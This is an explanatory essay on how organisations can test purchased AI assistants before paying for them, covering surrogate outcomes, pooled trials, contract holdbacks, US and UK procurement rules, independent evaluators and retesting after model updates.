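If repeat contacts were a perfect surrogate for renewals, two customers who both wrote once would be equally likely to renew, even if an AI had drafted the replies to only one of them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this requires that the assistant affect renewals only through repeat contacts, and that no hidden factor influence both repeat contacts and renewals.

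A single measure rarely captures the whole effect. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the later outcome. The company would use old records to learn how repeat contacts, ratings and early usage predict renewal. It would then predict the renewal rate for each group in its trial and subtract one from the other. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's three assumptions: no unmeasured factor influences both who gets the system and the results, the early measures together meet Prentice's criterion, and the link between them and the outcome is the same in the old records as in the trial.

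Suppose the company predicts renewals from repeat contacts alone, and that 70% of past customers who wrote once renewed, compared with 60% of those who had to write again. If 20% of customers have to write again, the predicted renewal rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60%, or 68.0%. At 18%, it is 68.2%, a gain of 0.2 points. To detect a gain that small by measuring renewals directly, the company would need about 850,000 customers in each group. With repeat contacts as a surrogate, it needs only a few thousand, but it has to assume that the prediction is right. Participants in Sigerson's workshop warned that such estimates often look far more precise than they should, because the interval leaves out the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

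The assumption that repeat contact causes the whole ten-point gap in renewals looks doubtful. Customers with a badly faulty product may both write again and leave, so sparing them the second message wouldn't keep them. If repeat contact causes only half of the gap, the true gain is 0.1 points.

Experience with surrogates is fairly encouraging for online services. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months, and after the first month of data the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effects. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the method on 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of faster testing outweighed the loss of reliability. Sigerson and colleagues report that decisions at Netflix based on two weeks of data agreed with those based on two months in 95% of experiments.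 But agreeing on whether to launch a change is easier than predicting the size of its effect, and two months of data may not show what happens over two years. Their participants also expected simple surrogates to do worse for new products and radical changes, and a company's first AI assistant could well be both.

Sometimes a surrogate moves in the opposite direction from the outcome it stands in for. Microsoft's search engine Bing once deliberately gave some users worse results. Those users put more effort into refining their searches, which could have looked like higher engagement, but they gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Most participants in Sigerson's workshop thought such reversals were rare, but they expected them in some cases, including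 when the quality of content changes, as it does when an assistant writes replies.

A surrogate that worked for one version may fail for the next. If an update makes it harder to reach a person, some customers would give up and might leave. Repeat contacts might fall to 15%, and the index would predict that renewals rise to 68.5%, because the old records came from a time when silence usually meant that the problem was solved. Participants in the workshop gave a similar example, in which engagement after seven days might predict engagement after sixty until a team starts sending a notification every seventh day.

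Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. The company could choose the assistant based on its 14-day results, keep a comparison group for two years, and then check whether renewals changed as predicted. Few buyers have enough past trials to build an index from experiments alone, so most must rely on records or on other organizations' trials. In either case, they should recheck the surrogate after any update that changes how the system works.

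### When a buyer has too few cases

The Swiss refugee trial took almost three and a half years to assign 2,050 cases. A small buyer could run a trial for that long, but the vendor would probably have replaced the product by then.

Several buyers can run one trial together. Suppose ten companies each have 1,200 cases and randomize half of them. Each company's own confidence interval would be about 4.4 points either way, which is too wide to be useful, but together they can estimate their average effect to within 1.4 points. Each company should randomize its own cases, so that differences between companies don't distort the result, and all should use the same product version and definition of a repeat contact. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests stating every result in a standard form that names the people, the kind of AI access, the size of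 the effect, the comparison and the period, which makes results easier to combine.

A pooled trial gives up some local detail. If the average reduction is two points but true effects vary between companies with a standard deviation of two points, about one company in six gets no benefit or is worse off. A company can improve its own estimate by combining it with the average:

best estimate = average + *w* × (own result − average)

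where *w* is the variance of true effects between companies divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the company's own estimate due to chance. In this example *w* is about 0.44. A company that measured a fall of five points should therefore expect about 3.3, because its result was probably partly luck.

A buyer can also run a smaller test by accepting more risk of error. If the software company tolerates a one-in-ten chance of passing a useless assistant, instead of one in forty, it needs about 3,500 cases in each group instead of 6,000 when it randomizes cases. That may be sensible for a cheap subscription that it can cancel. The company could also measure something less variable, such as the time each case takes, but it would then learn about its own costs and not its customers' problems.

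Relying on a trial from a similar organization takes the least effort but provides the weakest evidence. Alibaba's assistant did not measurably change repeat contacts, while the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied helped agents resolve more problems, so a buyer can't assume that one support assistant's results will hold for another. The buyer should look for a trial of the same version of the product, with staff who have similar experience and the same authority to solve problems. It can then test the assistant's accuracy on its own cases through what Jabbour and colleagues describe as a shadow study, in which evaluators see a system's output but nobody acts on it. If the assistant is much less accurate than it was in the original trial, the buyer has a good reason not to rely on that trial. Even if it is just as accurate, the buyer still has to assume that its staff will use the assistant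 and that its customers will benefit as much as those in the trial.

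## How would the test be tied to acceptance, payment and updates?

A trial protects a buyer only if acceptance or payment depends on the result. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer checks the delivered product against the specification and must pay if it matches. This works for a printer because most of its faults show on the first day. An AI assistant can match its specification on delivery and still leave customers no better off, and the buyer may not find out until months after paying.

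The US Social Security Administration had this problem with a telephone system that did not use AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency hired Verizon in 2020 under a contract that specified the technical components in great detail but included little about whether callers would get help. The system went live in December 2023, and the agency abandoned it the following August after spending more than $160 million. It still paid Verizon the rest of the $125 million contract. The agency's inspector general found that the contract had too few performance standards and incentives to hold the vendor to account. Before choosing a replacement, the agency tested a candidate with real callers at one call centre in Pennsylvania.

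### Acceptance in stages

The software company in the earlier example can divide acceptance of its support assistant into three stages. The first is a technical check of security, compatibility with the company's case records, and accuracy on a few hundred old cases. This takes a week or two and can end a bad purchase at little cost. In the second stage, the company gives the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its teams for a limited live trial. The third is final acceptance, which follows the last customers' 14-day follow-up if the result meets the pass rule.

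The contract has to cover the trial period, when the company will be using the software and the vendor could argue that this counts as acceptance. US federal rules state that the law may treat an agency's silence as acceptance if it doesn't promptly give notice of rejection. The contract should therefore say that use during the trial is not acceptance. To protect the vendor, it should also set a date for the result and treat the assistant as accepted if the company misses that date through its own fault.

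The contract also needs to specify what happens if the trial fails, or the company and the vendor will end up arguing about it. The company might leave without penalty, pay a lower price, or let the vendor fix the product and try again.

### What US rules already allow

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most US federal purchasing, already contains most of what an agency would need, but its text is changing. According to *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, by the law firm Wiley, a presidential order started a rewrite, and officials have been posting revised parts online for agencies to adopt before the formal rules are ready. Government Executive's *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (2026) reports that the first batch of formal proposals came out in June 2026. The aim is to remove rules that no statute requires.

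The rewrite kept most of the provisions that matter for testing. The table draws mainly on the revised texts of Part 46 (quality assurance) and Part 37 (services) in *FAR Overhaul*.

| Provision | What it offers an agency | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of acceptance | Acceptance may come before, at or after delivery, as the contract provides | Present |
| Inspection rights | No contract may prevent the government from inspecting what it buys | Present |
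| Surveillance plans | A plan listing the work to monitor and how to monitor it | Present in Part 46, gone from Part 37 |
| Statement of work | Service contracts based on performance must describe the required outcome, with measurable standards where practicable | Present |
| Vendor's evidence | Vendors must keep proof of quality and supply it when the contract requires | Removed |

Ho and colleagues relied on the provision removed in the last row when they argued that federal rules put the burden of proof on AI vendors. Schwabe's *Part 46* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows the whole section on vendors' responsibilities struck out. An agency can still demand the same evidence, but it has to write the demand into the contract.

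Both versions also direct agencies to rely on a commercial vendor's own testing until the vendor offers its service for acceptance. Agencies must still make sure that the service meets the contract's requirements, so the rule allows a trial at the acceptance stage. But a cautious official could easily read the rule as a reason not to test, especially if the contract never mentions effects. If the contract requires only 99.9% uptime, for example, the agency only has to check uptime.

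The rules also allow for *first article testing*, in which an agency tests an early example of a product before approving the rest. *Subpart 9.3* (2026) tells officials to consider the cost, the delay, the risk of skipping the test, and cheaper ways to ensure quality. These tests are not normally required for commercial products, which include most AI tools, so an agency would have to choose to run one.

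The White House budget office has issued separate guidance for AI in memo M-25-22. According to Ho and colleagues, the memo requires AI contracts to support regular monitoring and independent evaluation, and calls for surveillance plans with measurable outcomes. It also forbids terms that stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test results internally. Ho and colleagues want the office to confirm that "internally" includes evaluators the agency has hired, since otherwise a vendor might object to showing them the results. The memo is less durable than a statute because a new administration can withdraw it.

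Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations* describes new official advice for agencies to treat a surveillance plan as a "living document" and monitor performance continuously. That suits software that keeps changing, but monitoring alone does not provide a comparison group.

In Britain, under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public bodies must set at least three performance indicators for most contracts worth more than £5 million and publish the supplier's results at least once a year. A council could make an AI tool's measured effect on residents one of these indicators, but it could also choose only uptime, response speed and punctual invoices, which don't measure that effect.

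### Holding back part of the price

Suppose the software company signs a $1 million contract and holds back 30% until the assistant passes its trial. The vendor receives $700,000 whatever happens. If the assistant achieves the two-point fall in repeat contacts that the trial was designed to detect, it has an 80% chance of passing, and the vendor can expect

$700,000 + 0.8 × $300,000 = $940,000.

An assistant that does nothing still has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so its vendor can expect $707,500.

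The difference of $232,500 gives vendors a reason to offer good products, but the company still pays at least $700,000 for a useless one. Software also costs little to supply once it exists. A vendor that spends $200,000 serving this customer can expect a profit of over $500,000 from an assistant it knows to be worthless.

The company is much safer if most of the price is due after the trial. It could pay $100,000 for the trial period and owe the other $900,000 only if the assistant passes. The vendor of a good assistant would then receive an average of $820,000, and the vendor of a useless one $122,500.

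Good vendors will charge for the risk of failing the test by bad luck. With the 30% holdback, a vendor that wants to receive $1 million on average must ask for about $1,064,000. A trial with 90% power reduces that price to about $1,031,000 but needs a third more cases.

Offering a retest to vendors that fail can achieve more. With one fresh trial allowed, a good assistant passes 96% of the time and a useless one 4.9%. This raises the expected income of the good assistant's vendor by $48,000, to $988,000, and that of the useless one's vendor by only about $7,300. The vendor should pay for the retest. Standard federal contracts for supplies already let the government charge a vendor for reinspection after a rejection. After a failure, a retest is worth about $240,000 to the vendor of a good assistant and $7,500 to the vendor of a useless one. If it costs $50,000, only a vendor that believes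 in its product will ask for it.

A single pass mark is harsh on a tool that achieves half the target. The company could instead pay $150,000 for each point by which repeat contacts fall in the trial, up to $300,000. The table compares the two rules for a trial with 6,000 cases in each group.

| True fall in repeat contacts | Chance of passing | Expected payment, pass or fail | Expected payment, per point |
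|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | $7,500 | $44,000 |
| One point | 28% | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| Two points | 80% | $240,000 | $257,000 |

Paying per point is fairer to the vendor of the half-good tool, but it gives the vendor of the useless one $44,000 on average, because vendors earn money from lucky results and aren't charged for unlucky ones. The cap keeps one very lucky trial from pushing the payment over budget, but it also means that the vendor earns nothing for improvement beyond two points. Pass or fail is the better rule for a first purchase, when the company doesn't know whether the assistant works at all, and paying per point makes more sense at renewal.

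Guardrail measures should be able to block the final payment. Otherwise, the vendor could offset a rise in complaints with a fall in repeat contacts. Each measure also adds to the vendor's risk, which is another reason to have only a few. With two independent guardrail measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good assistant's chance of passing drops from 80% to 72%, and its vendor's expected income to about $917,000.

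### Risks that the buyer controls

An assistant can fail because the company never gave staff their logins, or because company rules forbid the refund that would solve the customer's problem, as at Alibaba. A vendor that has to bear such risks will charge for them or decline the contract. Finkenstadt and Cummins cite a survey of 259 buyers and sellers, which found that sellers of very new products see much more risk in contracts based on economic results than in contracts based on keeping a system available. These sellers have too little experience of how the product will fit into customers' work.

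The contract can list the buyer's duties in a form that both sides can check. For example, the buyer might promise that 95% of staff in the chosen teams will have working access on the first day, and that its refund rules will not change during the trial. If the buyer breaks a promise, the trial starts again at the buyer's expense.

The vendor should bear most of the risk that staff won't use the assistant once they have it. Otherwise, the vendor could blame every failure on low usage and still get paid for software that people have good reason to ignore.

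The buyer may also be tempted to cheat. Under the 30% holdback, it saves $300,000 if the trial fails, and it could keep that money while still using an assistant that works. The contract should require the buyer, after a failed trial, to either give up the assistant or pay an agreed price to keep it.

### Who should measure the effect

The vendor and the managers who chose the assistant want it to pass, while the finance department may prefer to save $300,000. An outside evaluator could reduce these conflicts of interest, but much depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator.

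The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new system, assigned auditors to those plants at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

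Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the researchers' own teams found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a trial of an AI system. Still, the auditors who had misled the regulator were qualified professionals, and changing whom they depended on made them far more honest. So a buyer should give little weight to a certificate from an evaluator that the vendor picked and paid.

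Kalkar and colleagues draw the same lesson from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. They would also bar evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate, because hoping for that work could influence their findings. In September 2026 California passed a law that lets evaluators earn official recognition but doesn't require anyone to use them.

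No such fund exists for ordinary AI purchases, but a buyer can copy much of the Indian design. Both sides could agree on a list of three evaluators before signing and draw one at random. The evaluator would receive the same fee whatever the result, paid from money both sides deposited in advance. The evaluator would take the figures from the company's records, and a second analyst could recheck the calculations and phone a random sample of customers.

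Public agencies could share a team of evaluators. Ho and colleagues point to the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small federal unit that had completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015, using records those agencies already held. The office no longer exists. A company's internal audit department could do similar work if it reports to someone other than the managers who bought the system.

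### When the vendor changes the model

Because a finding holds only for the version tested, Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should review it whenever an updated model goes into use or other parts of the system change substantially. Federal purchasing applies a similar idea to physical goods. *9.303 Use* (2026) lists situations in which first article testing may be appropriate for a product the government has bought before, including when the vendor's processes or specifications have changed or the product has had problems in use.

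Some vendors change their products every few weeks, so a buyer who ran a full trial after every update would always be testing. The contract can instead make the amount of retesting depend on the change.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Security fix or new screen layout | The vendor notifies the company |
| Revised instructions to the model, or a minor model version | The company repeats the technical check and watches the holdout |
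| New underlying model, new powers such as issuing refunds, or use with a new group of customers | The company runs another live trial |

The vendor shouldn't be the only one to decide which row applies. The company can keep a private set of a few hundred old cases and run them through each new version. If the advice changes in substance in more than, say, 10% of the replies, the company treats the update as major, whatever the vendor calls it. A vendor that builds on another company's model may get little warning of changes to that model, so the contract should require it to pass on any notice it gets.

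A holdout keeps the estimate current between trials, but it detects changes slowly. If the company handles 66,000 cases a year and holds out 5% of them, three months of results give a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The company would notice if an update made the service much worse, but it could not tell whether a two-point benefit had disappeared. After a major update, it can raise the holdout to half of all cases for about two months and then lower it again. A year of the normal holdout gives a margin of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to help set the renewal price.

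The company may also want the right to return to the old version if the new one fails. Large customers can sometimes negotiate this, but vendors retire old models because running them costs money. A smaller buyer may have to settle for the right to cancel and get back anything it paid in advance.

### Does a test cost more than it saves?

The main case against testing is that it costs money and time, and sometimes rejects a good product. Suppose an assistant costs $1 million over five years. If it works, it is worth $1.5 million to the company, or $25,000 a month, and if it doesn't, it is worth nothing. The company can buy it outright, or it can spend $100,000 on an evaluation, pay the vendor $100,000 of the price for a two-month trial, and pay the rest only if the assistant passes. The table shows the company's expected gain or loss, including the benefit lost if the assistant works, because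 half the teams go without it during the trial.

| Chance that the assistant works | Buy without a test | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$550,000 | −$76,000 | Do neither |
| 50% | −$250,000 | +$21,000 | Test |
| 70% | +$50,000 | +$119,000 | Test |
| 90% | +$350,000 | +$216,000 | Buy |

With these numbers, the test is worth its cost when the company thinks the chance of success is between about 46% and 77%. Above that range, the larger danger is that a trial with 80% power will reject a good assistant. The earlier estimate of a trial's value was therefore too high, because it counted the bad purchases that a trial prevents but not the good ones it also prevents.

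Larger purchases make testing more attractive, because the cost of a trial rises much more slowly than the price of the contract. Suppose the price and the value are both ten times higher, and the company doubles its spending on the evaluation and the trial fee, to $200,000 each, for a trial with 95% power. Testing first is then better by about $320,000, even if the company is 90% sure that the assistant works. A $1 million trial of the Social Security phone system would have cost less than 1% of what the agency lost.

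These calculations leave out the harm a bad tool can do. Michigan's fraud detection system harmed tens of thousands of people, and a buyer that accounts for such harm should test even when it is fairly confident the tool works.

The delay is usually modest when results appear quickly. In the example, keeping the assistant from half the teams for two months costs $25,000 if the assistant works. Ho and colleagues add that tests can speed up innovation, because vendors then have to compete on results instead of marketing, and useful tools spread faster. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence. The objection is stronger when the outcome takes years to appear, and the buyer then has to base acceptance on a surrogate.

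Small vendors have more reason to worry. Waiting four months for $300,000 costs about $15,000 if the vendor borrows at 15% a year, which most could manage. A one-in-five chance of losing the whole amount through bad luck is more serious, because the loss might bankrupt a start-up. The buyer can help by allowing a retest, combining a smaller holdback with an easy right to cancel, or paying for the first evaluation.

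A test also gives an unknown company a way to beat a famous one. In earlier research that Finkenstadt and Cummins describe, US defence purchasing staff choosing between hypothetical offers would accept a price up to 41% higher for a high-confidence quality rating than for a low-confidence one. Real purchases may differ, but a small vendor could show buyers a good trial result.

Test results go out of date as models change, but the company can reuse much of the work behind them. Once it has defined a repeat contact, connected its records and written software to assign teams at random, the next trial is cheaper. The company also keeps what it learned about its own organization. Failing results go out of date too, so a vendor that failed with last year's model should be able to come back with a better one.

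### When to skip the test

Cheap subscriptions and tools whose mistakes users spot at once seldom justify a trial. Federal rules similarly let officials accept goods on a vendor's certificate when a defect would cause only a small loss, or when the vendor's record suggests that it would fix any fault without a dispute.

The need for an independent evaluation depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a company that uses the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, where only the screening may need an independent evaluation. They would consider how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how many people it could affect, and whether those people can challenge a decision.

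A test is also wasted if the result can't change anything. Some AI features come bundled with software that an organization cannot drop, and some buyers have already promised their board that the system will stay. If the buyer can still switch the feature off for some staff, a trial may be worth running. Otherwise, the buyer would do better to spend the money finding and correcting errors.
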